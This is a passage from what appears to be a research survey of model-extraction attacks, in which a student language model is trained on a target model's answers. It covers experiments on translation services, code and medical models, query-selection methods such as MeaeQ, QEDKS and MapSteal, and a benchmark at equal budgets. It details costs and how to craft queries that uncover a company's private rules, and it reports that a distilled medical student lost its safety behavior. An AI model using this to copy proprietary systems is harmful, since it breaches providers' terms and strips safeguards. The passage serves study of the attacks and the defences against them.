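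The researchers then copied three commercial services. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public translation dataset to Google, Bing and Systran, and trained one student on each service's German translations. All three students came within 0.5 BLEU points of their targets. On TED talks, which were unlike the query sentences, they came within 0.9 points.

The case for imitation is strongest in their Nepali-to-English test. Google's service scored 22.1, while the best public system scored 15.1. The student scored 22.0 using about 2.1 million Nepali sentences from Wikipedia and other web pages. By the earlier formula, it recovered almost all of Google's advantage over the best public system.

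These students needed millions of queries because they did not start from a pretrained model and had to learn both languages from the target's translations. Translating the English sentences would have cost $6,000 at Bing's official prices or $12,803 at Google's. The paper's estimate of $10 assumes that the imitator collects the translations from a free demonstration page and pays only for a cheap cloud computer.

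Translation is also an unusually easy service to query. Any sentence in the source language is a useful prompt, and the web contains billions of them. The result may not extend to a translation service that a company has customized with its own terminology, because general sentences would teach a student to translate but would rarely contain the company's product names.

### One skill from a general model

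Later researchers copied a single skill from a large general model. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on three programming tasks. They took their prompts from public code datasets and tested the student models on different datasets. Their better student, CodeT5, had only 220 million parameters.

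The researchers also trained the same student on the answers that came with the public datasets. Success was similarity to the reference answers in the test data, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Queries | Target | Student before training | Student trained on public answers | Student trained on target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python from a description | 2,000 | 27.5 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 24.8 |
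| Translate Java into C# | 10,000 | 69.2 | 4.4 | 27.2 | 72.2 |
| Summarize code in a sentence | 8,000 | 12.9 | 3.8 | 17.3 | 17.7 |

The target's answers were far more useful than the public ones for the first two tasks, but they added less than half a point for summaries. The student outscored the target at summarizing mostly because the scoring used very short reference summaries, such as "Patch a resource", and text-davinci-003 tended to write long ones. Li and colleagues report that the students outperformed the target by 10.33% on average, and this average depends mainly on the summaries.

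The choice of prompt mattered as much as the number of queries. The student scored 72.2 when the prompts for translating Java contained a few worked examples, and 36.3 when they didn't. The examples probably showed the target what form of answer would score well on the test. They also made each query longer. In the summary task, using four examples instead of one raised the student's score from 14.2 to 17.7, but the same number of queries cost almost four times as much.

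The Python task needed the fewest queries. With 5% of the budget, about 100 queries, the student scored 42% higher than one trained on public answers. With all 2,000 queries, it scored 115% higher. However, the scores measure how closely code resembles a reference, and two programs that do the same thing can look different. The researchers compared the student only with the reference answers, so the study doesn't measure its fidelity to the imitated model.

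In *Model Leeching* (2023), Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied ChatGPT's ability to find answers in a passage. They used the roughly 100,000 passages and questions of SQuAD 1.1, the same dataset behind Krishna's passage target. With a fixed template, they asked ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo for the exact answer and the sentence containing it, or "UNSURE" if it couldn't answer. About a sixth of the examples failed because of request errors or unusable replies, leaving 83,335, of which 76,130 were used for training. Collecting the data took 48 hours and cost $50.

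The best student was RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. It gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT to 73% of the held-out questions. Measured against SQuAD's own answers, it was right 75% of the time and ChatGPT 74%.

As a baseline, Birch and colleagues trained the same kinds of student on SQuAD's public answers, and these did about as well at the task. The $50 spent on queries therefore added very little capability beyond what the free dataset already provided. But students trained on ChatGPT's answers matched ChatGPT up to about 10% more closely than those trained on the public ones. This fidelity covers only the choice of answer, not the writing style, on which the method did poorly in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

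Both studies used general models, and the researchers chose skills for which public datasets existed. No public dataset covers an insurer's private rules. This makes each good query more valuable, because there is no free substitute for the assistant's answers, but it also makes good queries harder to find, because there is no ready-made list of them.

### A medical model

Jahan and Sun ran the experiment closest to the subject of specialized language models in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (December 2025). They copied Meditron-7B, a language model for medicine. They sent it 48,000 questions from four public medical datasets, picked 25,000 of the question-answer pairs at random, and used them to train a rank-8 LoRA adapter on LLaMA-3 8B.

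Meditron's weights are public, so an imitator could download the model. The researchers treated it as a closed service to study what someone could learn from its answers alone.

They describe the student as a high-fidelity copy. Their measurements, made on held-out medical questions, don't support this:

| Models compared | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Student and Meditron | 0.416 | 0.348 |
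| Untrained LLaMA-3 and Meditron | 0.495 | 0.320 |
| Student and untrained LLaMA-3 | 0.541 | 0.509 |

BERTScore and cosine similarity both estimate how close two texts are in meaning. By BERTScore, LLaMA-3 resembled Meditron less after training on Meditron's answers than it had before. By cosine similarity, the trained student was only slightly closer to Meditron. On both measures, it remained most similar to its own base. The paper's discussion gives 0.5411 as the student's BERTScore similarity to Meditron, but the results list that figure for the comparison with the untrained base.

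When Jahan and Sun increased the number of training pairs from 5,000 to 25,000, BERTScore rose from 0.5366 to 0.5413. That gain is about the same as the standard deviation between repeated training runs, 0.0045, so it is little evidence that more queries helped. The scores are also so close to the student's similarity to its own base model that it is unclear whether they measure similarity to Meditron at all.

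The main evaluation also doesn't show how capable the student is, because it compares texts rather than scoring how many medical questions the student answered correctly. Even a good score would need a baseline, because LLaMA-3 is newer than the model Meditron was built on and may already have been able to answer many of these public questions.

This doesn't show that medical models are hard to copy, because the target and student had different bases, and similarity scores can be low for two correct answers if one is a single letter and the other a paragraph. The experiment mostly shows that even a large number of queries supports few conclusions without a clear test of what the student has learned. The safety result was clearer. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful medical requests, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the untrained base, so it did not learn the target's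 safety behavior.

The reported cost of about $12 is also unclear. Jahan and Sun mention it together with 16 hours of training on one A100 GPU and 27.83 million tokens of queries, and say it is based on "commercial API pricing". It works out to 75 cents per hour of training or 43 cents per million tokens. Either price is plausible, so the figure probably covers only one of these expenses. Because Meditron is an open model, the researchers also did not need to pay a provider for its answers, as they might for a private model's.

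### Law, finance and secret adapters

Work from 2026 extended these tests to other professions, though mostly with general models as targets. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, used GPT-4.1 as the target and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student, with between 100 and 2,000 queries. They counted how often the two models agreed on public questions about medicine, company finances and American case law. Li, Zhang and Dong (2026), in *MapSteal*, also queried GPT-4.1, and 500 question-answer pairs raised their students' scores on medical and cybersecurity tests by a fraction of a point to almost ten points.

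To build a defense they were testing, Dai and Dong collected 1,500 correct but obsolete or marginal pieces of knowledge in medicine, such as the old theory that disease comes from an imbalance of the body's humors, and another 1,500 in finance. Training on these items did not raise a student's agreement with the target on the test questions. Dai and Dong had selected the items for this property, so the result doesn't show how common such questions are. It does show that a prompt can belong to the right field and receive a correct answer, yet teach the student nothing useful.

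The protocol study by Xie and colleagues comes closer to the case of a company's private adapter on a known base. Its data owner has some labeled examples and could train a local model on them without seeing the provider's adapter. On three of the four tasks, two about the sentiment of reviews and one about news topics, this local model agreed with the provider's model on up to 92.2% of test inputs. The best copy on each of these tasks agreed on at least 93.9%, a small improvement.

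The fourth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was the hardest. The local model agreed with the provider's model on at most 72.4% of inputs, while the copies agreed with it on 82.9% to 93.0%. Access to the target helped most where the imitator's own data was least adequate. As with the earlier results, a service that returns only text would reveal less.

Published experiments that use only text to copy a privately tuned legal or financial model, or a company's customized assistant, are hard to find. Companies have little reason to offer their models for such tests, and a researcher who queried one without permission would probably breach its terms of use.

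### Which skills needed few queries

Recognizing the tone of a review was among the easiest skills to copy. Krishna's student reached 89.6% accuracy with about 6,700 Wikipedia sentences, compared with the target's 93.1%, and further queries added at most two points. The ability to write short Python programs also improved quickly, with about 100 queries. In both cases the base model had already learned the relevant language, so the student mainly had to learn what kind of answer to give.

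Judging whether one sentence follows from another was much harder. With Wikipedia text, the student scored 68.0% after 39,000 queries, 77.8% after 393,000 and 79.3% after 3.9 million. The last tenfold increase in queries added only 1.5 points and left the student well short of the target's 85.8%.

The prompts seem to have been the main obstacle. When the researchers trained a BERT model directly on a tenth of the task's original examples, about 39,000, it scored 81.9%. No student trained on Wikipedia text did as well, even with 100 times as many examples. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the original examples came with human labels. But the students learned from sentence pairs made by replacing three random words, and such pairs rarely contain the subtler relations between real sentences.

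For finding answers in a passage, by contrast, more queries kept helping. The student's score rose from 72.4 with about 8,800 queries to 89.4 with 876,000, which was 1.2 points below the target. Crude prompts can work at a large scale if they still require the skill being copied, but they work badly if they leave out the cases that make a task difficult. For example, random questions about claims would work badly if they never mentioned when the customer reported the damage.

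### How research targets differ from commercial ones

The translation services are the only specialized commercial products among these targets, and the experiment on them succeeded. But many companies sell translation, and any ordinary sentence exercises that skill. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were also commercial, but general-purpose. Meditron is specialized but public. The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers resemble a private fine-tune of a public base model, but they choose from a few labels or point to words in a passage, while an assistant writes its answers.

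None of these experiments tests knowledge that only one company has. Researchers trained or tested the targets with public datasets, so an imitator could find suitable prompts, and sometimes correct answers, without querying the target. A student could match such a target on every benchmark in this section without learning any private rules.

Commercial assistants may also have parts outside the model. If the insurer's assistant looks up a customer's policy before answering, its reply depends partly on a document that the student has no access to. A student trained on such replies may learn to state policy details confidently but get them wrong for the next customer.

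An insurer could run a more relevant experiment on its own model. It knows which public base the model uses and has a list of its own rules, so it could train students on different numbers of the assistant's answers and score them separately on general insurance questions and on those rules. The public base would supply b in the formula for R. The 30-day limit is a convenient test item because the base is unlikely to have learned it and a student's answer is easy to mark as right or wrong.

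## Queries chosen for what they will teach

Active selection looks for prompts like the missing ones about reporting dates, using signs of what the student hasn't learned or what earlier queries haven't shown about the target. A fair test compares it with a random sample of the same size, because choosing prompts at random takes no effort. Several well-known gains were measured against other baselines.

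### Picking from a pool

The simplest methods start with a large pool of existing text. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, copied image and text classifiers this way, using unlabeled public data. Their loop has four steps:

1. Send the target a small random batch from the pool and train a student on the answers.
2. Have the student label everything left in the pool.
3. Send the target the examples on which the student is least certain.
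4. Retrain the student on all the answers so far, and repeat until the budget runs out.

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the student gives answer c the probability p_c, then

H = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c, summed over the possible answers

If the student model assigns a 50% probability to a claim being covered, the entropy H is 1 bit. If it assigns 99% to one outcome, H is 0.08 bits. The imitator would send the first claim and skip the second.

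Pal and colleagues extracted their targets with as few as 10% to 30% of the examples in the pool. An earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), reports that 30,000 queries gave 2.11 times the performance of a uniform noise baseline on text and 4.70 times on images. The baseline used no real examples, so these figures combine the benefit of choosing examples with the benefit of using real ones. Shukla, one of the researchers, compared selection rules with each other in a thesis. A rule that combined two existing techniques beat both in most experiments.

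Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) ran the more useful comparison with random text in *MeaeQ*. They built four BERT classifiers that returned only the predicted label, and took all their prompts from Wikipedia. Their own method chooses every prompt in two stages before the first query.

The relevance filter uses a public model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The filter pairs each Wikipedia sentence with a description of the task, such as "This is a movie review," and keeps the sentence if the model gives at least a 95% probability that the description follows from it.

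Software converts the remaining sentences into vectors that represent their meaning, then clusters them into one group per query in the budget. The imitator sends the sentence nearest the center of each group, which spreads the queries across different meanings and avoids near-repeats.

The table shows how often the student agreed with the target, averaged over ten runs. The uncertainty column gives the results for ActiveThief's loop with entropy as the measure.

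| Task | Queries | Random draw | Uncertainty | Filter and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or not | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Tone of short film reviews | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Tone of long film reviews | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| News topic | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
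| | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

Random selection failed badly on hate speech because Wikipedia contains so little of it. The target gave one label up to 30 times as often as the other, so the student had very few examples of the rarer one. On news topics, where much of Wikipedia already resembles the task, careful selection helped much less. This follows from the coverage formula, in which filtering helps most when p is low in the pool.

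Selecting by uncertainty did poorly at the smallest budgets, probably because the uncertainty of a student model trained on so few examples is a poor guide to which examples it needs. As the budget grew, the lead of filtering and clustering over uncertainty selection shrank on all four tasks. Dai and colleagues also found that clustering mattered less at larger budgets. If the budget is as large as the filtered pool, every sentence forms its own group and clustering has no effect.

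The pool that prompts are drawn from can matter more than the method of choosing them. For long film reviews, Dai and colleagues also drew prompts at random from two collections of real reviews, the target's own training reviews and a separate collection. With 120 queries, the training reviews produced 75.5% agreement and the other reviews 70.8%, compared with 65.3% for filtering and clustering Wikipedia sentences. With 320 queries, the training reviews still did best at 84.7%, but the selected Wikipedia sentences overtook the other reviews, 79.9% to 76.5%.

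The method also worked when the target was ChatGPT with instructions to detect hate speech. After about 1,500 queries, the best of ten students agreed with ChatGPT on 85.4% of test sentences with filtering and clustering, 76.6% with uncertainty and 59.8% with random text. The best run overstates how well each method usually does, but their ranking matches the other experiments.

For the insurer's assistant, a relevance filter could easily find questions about claims in a large chat log, but it could not identify which ones involve the company's own rules. Clustering could even remove useful prompts, as Self-Instruct's word-overlap filter can. Two questions that differ only in a reporting date would probably fall into one cluster, and the imitator would send only one.

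### Writing prompts from the student's errors

A pool contains only prompts that have already been written, so another approach is to find where the student does badly and have a model write more prompts of that kind.

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, used ChatGPT as the target, as the judge and as the writer of new prompts. They started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and a LLaMA student, then repeated three stages:

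1. **Imitation.** Train the student on ChatGPT's answers to the current instructions.
2. **Discrimination.** Have ChatGPT score the student's answer and its own answer to each instruction, twice, with the order swapped. An instruction counts as hard if the student scores at least one point lower on average.
3. **Generation.** Have ChatGPT write 6,000 new instructions, half of them modeled on hard ones and half on easy ones. The easy half should cover rarer topics.

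Three rounds brought the total to 70,000 instructions, only 18,000 of them produced by the loop. The 13B student averaged 36.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 23.3% for Vicuna 13B and 48.9% for ChatGPT. Vicuna's prompts came from real users, so comparing the student with Vicuna doesn't isolate the effect of targeting errors.

Jiang and colleagues ran a more informative comparison by varying which instructions the new ones were modeled on. A 7B student reached 24.3% on the same tasks when the new instructions were modeled only on easy ones, 30.8% when they were modeled only on hard ones, 32.0% with an even mix, and 33.1% with two hard ones for each easy one. Hard prompts clearly helped more than easy ones. But none of these mixtures is a random draw, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain the imitator would have had without scoring anything.

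Scoring was also expensive. Jiang and colleagues made about 450,000 requests to train one student, or more than six for each training pair, and paid nearly $900. At the price GPT4All's builders paid for the same model family, $900 would have bought about 1.8 million answers, although the answers may have differed in length.

EvoKD adds a written diagnosis of the student's errors. In *Evolving Knowledge Distillation with Large Language Models and Active Learning*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT examples that a small student model had classified correctly and incorrectly, and asked it to describe the pattern in the errors. ChatGPT then used that description to write a batch of hard and easy examples, which it labeled in a separate conversation. The researchers tested the student on this batch to collect errors for the next round, then trained it on the same batch.

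With one labeled example per category, EvoKD reached an average F1 of 81.9 on five classification tasks. AugGPT, which uses ChatGPT to reword the existing examples without any information about the student, reached 69.4. Training on the full datasets gave 93.7. EvoKD's advantage over AugGPT fell from 12.5 points with one example per category to 3.8 with three and 1.5 with five, so diagnosing the student helped most when it had very few labeled examples.

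Finding the student's weaknesses may account for only part of that advantage. On two of the tasks, F1 fell by about seven points when Liu and colleagues stopped retraining the student on earlier batches, and by about as much when ChatGPT wrote and labeled examples in the same conversation. It fell by 22 points when they dropped the easy examples, apparently because a student trained only on its weak spots forgets what it could already do.

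*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these selection rules with random choice. In each round, the researchers used a rule to pick 1,000 seed questions. A stronger model, usually GPT-4o, wrote a new question modeled on each seed and answered it, and the researchers retrained the student on everything collected so far. They used four students with seven or eight billion parameters, each on a different mathematics or logic task.

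The best rule overall was also among the cheapest. It has the student answer each seed question and measures how unlikely the student finds its own answer. If the answer y has T tokens and g is the student,

U(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log g(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T

A student that gives each token a probability of 0.9 has a U of about 0.11, and one that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a U of about 0.69. The rule picks the seeds with the highest U and needs neither correct answers nor queries to the target. Kessler and colleagues had correct answers, but using the student's loss on them worked less well than using U.

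Choosing queries at random took between 33% and 100% more training examples to match the best rule on each task. This overstates the savings an imitator can expect, since nobody knows in advance which rule will be best. For example, one rule used a separate model to rate the student's answers. It did slightly better than U on logic puzzles but worse than random choice on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, where the rating model favored long answers.

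Lion's even mixture of hard and easy seeds barely beat random choice, and EvoKD's mixture of right and wrong answers did worse than random overall. Kessler and colleagues tested only these rules for choosing seeds, without EvoKD's written diagnosis, so the results don't refute the complete systems, but they make it doubtful that Lion's elaborate scoring was worthwhile.

Picking only questions that the student got wrong worked well on three of the four tasks but did clearly worse than random selection on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One possible reason is that a wrong answer is an unreliable sign of missing knowledge. Li and colleagues examined this before building MapSteal. Their student, Qwen3.5-4B, answered 195 medical questions incorrectly, and they excluded 16 as ambiguous or unsuitable. When they reworded the other 179, the student answered 129 correctly and got only 50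 (28%) wrong again.

An imitator who wrote new prompts about all 179 would therefore use much of the budget on things the student can already answer. But Li and colleagues call the test preliminary and caution that it does not show that student-guided methods are ineffective. A student that partly guesses will also correct some of its errors on any second attempt, and the researchers do not report how many right answers became wrong after rewording. Errors that depend on wording may still be worth training on, because real users word their questions in many ways.

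Noise in single questions also matters less when a rule picks a thousand at a time. Kessler and colleagues found that the difficulty of one seed poorly predicted the difficulty of the question written from it, but across batches, harder seeds reliably led to harder questions.

Rewording a question won't help a student that has never seen the insurer's private rules, such as the 30-day limit. But once the assistant has answered a question, the imitator can reword it and test the student several times without querying the assistant again. An error that persists across rewordings is better evidence of a missing rule than a single error.

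### Letting the target's answers open new questions

Errors reveal gaps only in topics the imitator has already asked about. The target's answers often mention things the question did not, and some methods use these to choose the next query.

*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents QEDKS, a method of choosing queries for an imitator who knows nothing about the target's field. QEDKS begins with general prompts that contain no specialist terms and extracts the names of concepts from the answers. It then writes four questions about each concept, asking for its definition, types, function and the larger whole it belongs to. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the question about types is "What are the major types or categories of anaphylaxis?"

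The questions go into a growing pool. In each round, QEDKS picks the question on which the student's own answer has the highest perplexity, which is e raised to the power U, so this is the uncertainty rule again. The target and the student both answer. Three kinds of follow-up can then add to the training data or the pool:

- If the two answers differ too much in meaning, QEDKS asks the target to explain the student's mistake. In the paper's example, the student has called anaphylaxis a chronic condition.
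- If the target's answer covers several subjects, QEDKS splits it into parts and writes a question about each, such as how anaphylaxis affects breathing.
- At regular intervals, it groups recent answers by meaning and moves a question from the smallest group to the front.

As written, the algorithm's budget counts rounds, not queries. A round that needs an explanation queries the target twice, so a budget of B rounds could take up to 2B queries. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in both medicine and finance, with significantly fewer queries.

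MapSteal chooses queries without using the student. It stores each possible question as a record with five fields: an object, the relevant facet of that object, a condition, the information sought, and the decision the answer should support. Some fields can be empty. The target answers one question and, in the same reply, proposes records for further questions. A proposal can introduce a new object, facet or condition, or keep all three and change the information sought. Software rejects invalid proposals and exact repeats, and converts each remaining record into a question when its turn comes.

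One starting question was about the typical features and initial management of acute appendicitis. A follow-up was about management in a patient with a penicillin allergy, and the next was about a patient allergic to both penicillin and fluoroquinolones, another class of antibiotics. Other branches covered complications in children and symptoms in elderly patients with cognitive impairment. The tree contained 14 questions, and people had written only the starting one.

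Proposed follow-ups accumulate much faster than the query budget allows MapSteal to ask them, so it needs a rule for choosing the next one. It picks the starting question from which it has asked the fewest follow-ups, then asks that question's oldest waiting follow-up. This keeps one productive topic from using up the budget, but it also gives unhelpful topics an equal share, because the rule doesn't estimate what the student would learn.

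Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the target and versions of Qwen3.5 with two, four and nine billion parameters as the students. Using about 500 pairs per field, they compared MapSteal with their own adaptations of EvoKD and QEDKS on three medical and three cybersecurity tests. MapSteal had the highest mean accuracy in 12 of the 18 combinations of student and test, and QEDKS had it in the other six.

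Those results don't show how much the follow-up questions added. For that, Li and colleagues compared the full 500 pairs with a small starting set. In medicine, the starting set was 40 pairs they had collected earlier. In the other fields, it was the answers to the starting questions alone. The table gives the results for the 4B student, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Field | Starting pairs | Change with 500 pairs | 95% interval |
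|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40 | +1.59 | +0.37 to +2.82 |
| Chemistry | 48 | +0.99 | −0.55 to +2.47 |
| Cybersecurity | 40 | +0.88 | +0.27 to +1.49 |
| Biology | 42 | +0.35 | not given |
| Business | 64 | −0.20 | −2.31 to +1.89 |
| Computer science | 46 | −0.57 | not given |
| Law | 48 | −2.35 | −3.57 to −1.14 |

More than 400 additional queries brought little or no gain. In medicine, the student averaged about 45.2% on the three tests before training, 47.3% after training on 40 pairs, and 48.9% after training on the full set, so 40 pairs produced more than half of the improvement. In computer science, 46 pairs raised accuracy by 5.57 points, and the next 454 slightly lowered it. A small set may mostly teach the student how to answer such questions, which would fit the earlier evidence about small training sets.

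Li and colleagues don't know why the law student got worse. The acquired answers may have been poor, since the researchers did not check their quality independently, or they may have been correct but irrelevant to the tests. Dai and Dong define knowledge as useful only relative to a particular set of tasks, and the chemistry results illustrate why. The follow-up questions raised the 9B student's score by 1.79 points on one group of chemistry tests and lowered it by 0.77 on another, although the interval for the loss included zero.

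The full version of MapSteal produced less varied questions than a simpler version with only objects and facets, but its student scored 1.17 points higher. Its questions covered 147 distinct medical objects, and 30.8% were near-duplicates, compared with 231 objects and 8.5% for the simpler version. Removing the step that changes conditions lowered the score by 1.05 points. These results suggest that it helps to stay on one subject and vary the circumstances, though each version's result comes from a single set of questions.

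Varying the circumstances in a question is a good way to learn company rules. A MapSteal-style search might move from a question about a hidden leak to one about a leak the customer reported late, and then to one about a leak reported after 31 days. This requires the assistant to return structured proposals along with its answer, which a model tuned for claims may do poorly or not at all. Asking follow-up questions about ordinary answers, as in QEDKS, is less demanding for the target.

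### When choosing beats a random draw

The clearest gains over random choice come from pools in which few prompts concern the task, such as Wikipedia when the task concerns hate speech. When every seed belonged to the task, as in the experiments by Kessler and colleagues, the best rule reduced the number of examples needed by between a quarter and a half. That is useful, but an imitator can't expect a tenfold reduction.

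Choosing examples must also cost less than it saves. With savings of that size, the advantage disappears once a chosen example costs 1.33 to 2 times as much as a random one. Rules that use only the student mainly require computing time, so they can stay below that limit when the target's answers are expensive. Methods that also use the target as a judge can easily exceed it. Kessler and colleagues found that such methods used far more of the stronger model's tokens on GSM8K, and concluded that the money would be better spent on generating more examples. MapSteal avoids separate scoring requests, but its queries are longer because each includes the current record and a list of earlier directions.

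Choosing in rounds also takes time, because the imitator has to wait for answers, retrain the student and score the candidates again before sending the next batch. The resulting prompts reflect one student's weaknesses, so they may suit another student less well. A filter like MeaeQ's or a search like MapSteal's doesn't depend on the student, so the imitator can collect the answers once and train several students on them.

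Many reported differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Over ten runs, MeaeQ's result for long film reviews at 120 queries had a standard deviation of nine points. In the MapSteal experiments, three separate EvoKD runs with the smallest student scored 31.4%, 45.6% and 46.6% on the same medical test. MapSteal had only one collection run per setting, with three students trained on the result. Its error bars therefore leave out the variation between collections, and a second collection run might change the order of methods only a point apart.

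Li and colleagues also did not compare MapSteal's follow-up questions with an equal number of medical questions drawn at random from a public exam set. Such questions are free and already resemble the tests. The experiment therefore shows that the follow-ups helped a little in medicine, but not that they worked better than questions picked at random.

For a company's specialized model, selecting queries by uncertainty misses rules on which the student is confidently wrong, as do guesses based on the base model alone. If the student has learned from general insurance texts that customers must report damage "promptly", U is low on questions about late reports, so they are not selected. Following up on the target's answers is more likely to uncover such rules. If the target mentions the 30-day limit while answering a general question about leaks, the next question can be what happens on day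 31.

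## Tests at equal query budgets, with and without defenses

Researchers usually test their own extraction methods with models, prompts and budgets they choose themselves. MeaeQ, Model Leeching and MapSteal, for example, were tested with different targets and students, and with budgets from a few hundred queries to tens of thousands. Nobody can tell from their scores which method is better, because an easier target, a stronger student or more suitable prompts can also raise a score. Liu and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark to hold these conditions equal.

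### Six methods with 1,000 queries each

The target in the main comparison is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that the benchmark treats as a closed service. Every student starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model of the same family, and trains a LoRA adapter. Four of the six methods send the same prompts from a shared pool, 80% of which comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M:

- **Plain imitation** trains the student on the target's answers as they are.
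- **SODA** takes the student from plain imitation and trains it to prefer the target's answers to its own.
- **GAD** trains a second model to tell the student's answers from the target's, and rewards the student when that model can't.
- **LoRD** has the student compare its own attempts at an answer.

The other two construct their own prompts. Model Leeching puts questions from the pool into a template and keeps only the parsed answer. QEDKS starts from three questions and adds 498 template questions and 499 follow-up questions.

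Accuracy in the table is the average over six public tests, which cover science, common sense, general knowledge, common misconceptions and grade-school math. Fidelity is BERTScore on 3,000 other prompts, scaled so that unrelated texts score about zero. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat an earlier one.

| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
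| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Plain imitation | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Plain imitation did as well as any more elaborate method. GAD's student scored highest on grade-school math, but it repeated itself constantly and scored 35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 59% for plain imitation.

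The smaller differences deserve little weight, because plain imitation scored 58.29% in another part of the benchmark, almost three points lower than here, with apparently the same models and budget. The ranking also changed with the models. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B as the student, QEDKS reached 63.34% and plain imitation 57.62%.

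The tables also leave out results for the untrained student and the target, so readers can't calculate R, the share of the target's advantage that each student recovered. The Llama student was already a capable chat model, and most of its 61% probably came from abilities it had before training. The benchmark also switched off QEDKS's rule for picking the questions on which the student is least certain, so it didn't test the full method.

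### Why more queries did not reliably help

Four of the methods also ran with 100 and 10,000 queries:

| Method | Accuracy at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | Fidelity at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
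| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries raised SODA's accuracy by about half a point and did not improve the other methods. The training settings suggest that this is not a reason for an imitator to stop at 100 queries.

Plain imitation trained on each example once and updated the student's weights after every 32 examples. With 100 queries, that is three or four updates, so the student hardly changed and its scores are probably close to the untrained model's. With 1,000 queries, it made about 31 updates, which is still very few.

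At 10,000 queries the student got worse, and its repetition rose from 0.12 to 0.46. Training on more of the target's answers should bring a student closer to the target, so the increase points to a problem in training, perhaps a failure to learn where answers end. Liu and colleagues did not tune the adapter settings for each budget, and they always kept the final version of the student, even if an earlier one was better. An imitator who saw the repetition would presumably change the settings and train again on the same answers.

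Model Leeching's decline is simpler to explain. Its student trained only on bare answers, at ten times the learning rate of plain imitation and with two passes over the data, so it wrote less like the target the longer it trained.

The prompts may matter too. Most of them were general chat, on which two Llama models probably agree already, so p in the coverage formula was low. More queries did help in the undefended experiments by Dai and Dong, where every prompt concerned the tested field. The student's agreement with GPT-4.1 on medical test questions rose from 62.3% after 500 queries to 68.5% after 1,000.

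The flat curves therefore apply to one training recipe on general prompts and aren't evidence that a company can safely answer 10,000 queries.

### LoRD's claim of 87% fewer queries

LoRD did worse than plain imitation in the benchmark, although its inventors reported that it needs far fewer queries. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, argue that ordinary training teaches a student to memorize one particular answer to each prompt. LoRD instead imitates preference tuning, usually the last stage in training a chat model:

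1. The student writes two answers of its own to a prompt that the target has already answered.
2. After some more training, LoRD checks which of the two has gained more probability. Since the target's answer guides the training, LoRD treats the one that gained more as the better answer, y⁺, and the other as the worse, y⁻.
3. The student then trains to make y⁺ more likely than y⁻, and the target's own answer y more likely than y⁻.

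With g(y) for the probability that the student gives to answer y, the loss is essentially

log[g(y⁻) / g(y⁺)] + clip(log[g(y⁻) / g(y)])

The clip function keeps the second term from dominating. If the student's better answer doesn't yet meet two fixed thresholds, LoRD uses the target's answer instead. Liang and colleagues repeated the cycle for 512 periods. Every period reuses the same answers from the target, so the method uses more computing time instead of more queries.

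The target was GPT-3.5-turbo, the student was Llama3-8B, and the main comparisons used 16 or 64 queries. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the student answered 62.2% of questions correctly before training, and the target answered 82.8%. With 64 queries, ordinary training raised the student's score to 76.0% and LoRD raised it to 78.5%, closing 67% and 79% of the initial gap (R). On summarization, the two methods did about equally well.

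The estimate that LoRD needs about 87% fewer queries than ordinary training comes from PIQA alone. Liang and colleagues started with four queries and added more until the scores stopped rising, so the figure depends on where one judges each curve to be flat. Their theoretical argument doesn't support a particular percentage. It concerns the number of queries needed to cover every possible prompt, which even with LoRD is about 10^50 for prompts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

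Both results can be right. Liang and colleagues trained and tested each student on a single task, with fewer than 100 queries. The benchmark mixed twelve sources of prompts and tested six tasks after 1,000 queries, by which point any early lead may have disappeared. It also ran LoRD for one period instead of 512. LoRD compares the student with its own earlier version, so running it for a single period probably limited its benefit. LoRD could still plausibly save queries on narrow tasks at very small budgets, which would matter to an imitator mainly if the target's answers were expensive.

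### Defenses that change the answers

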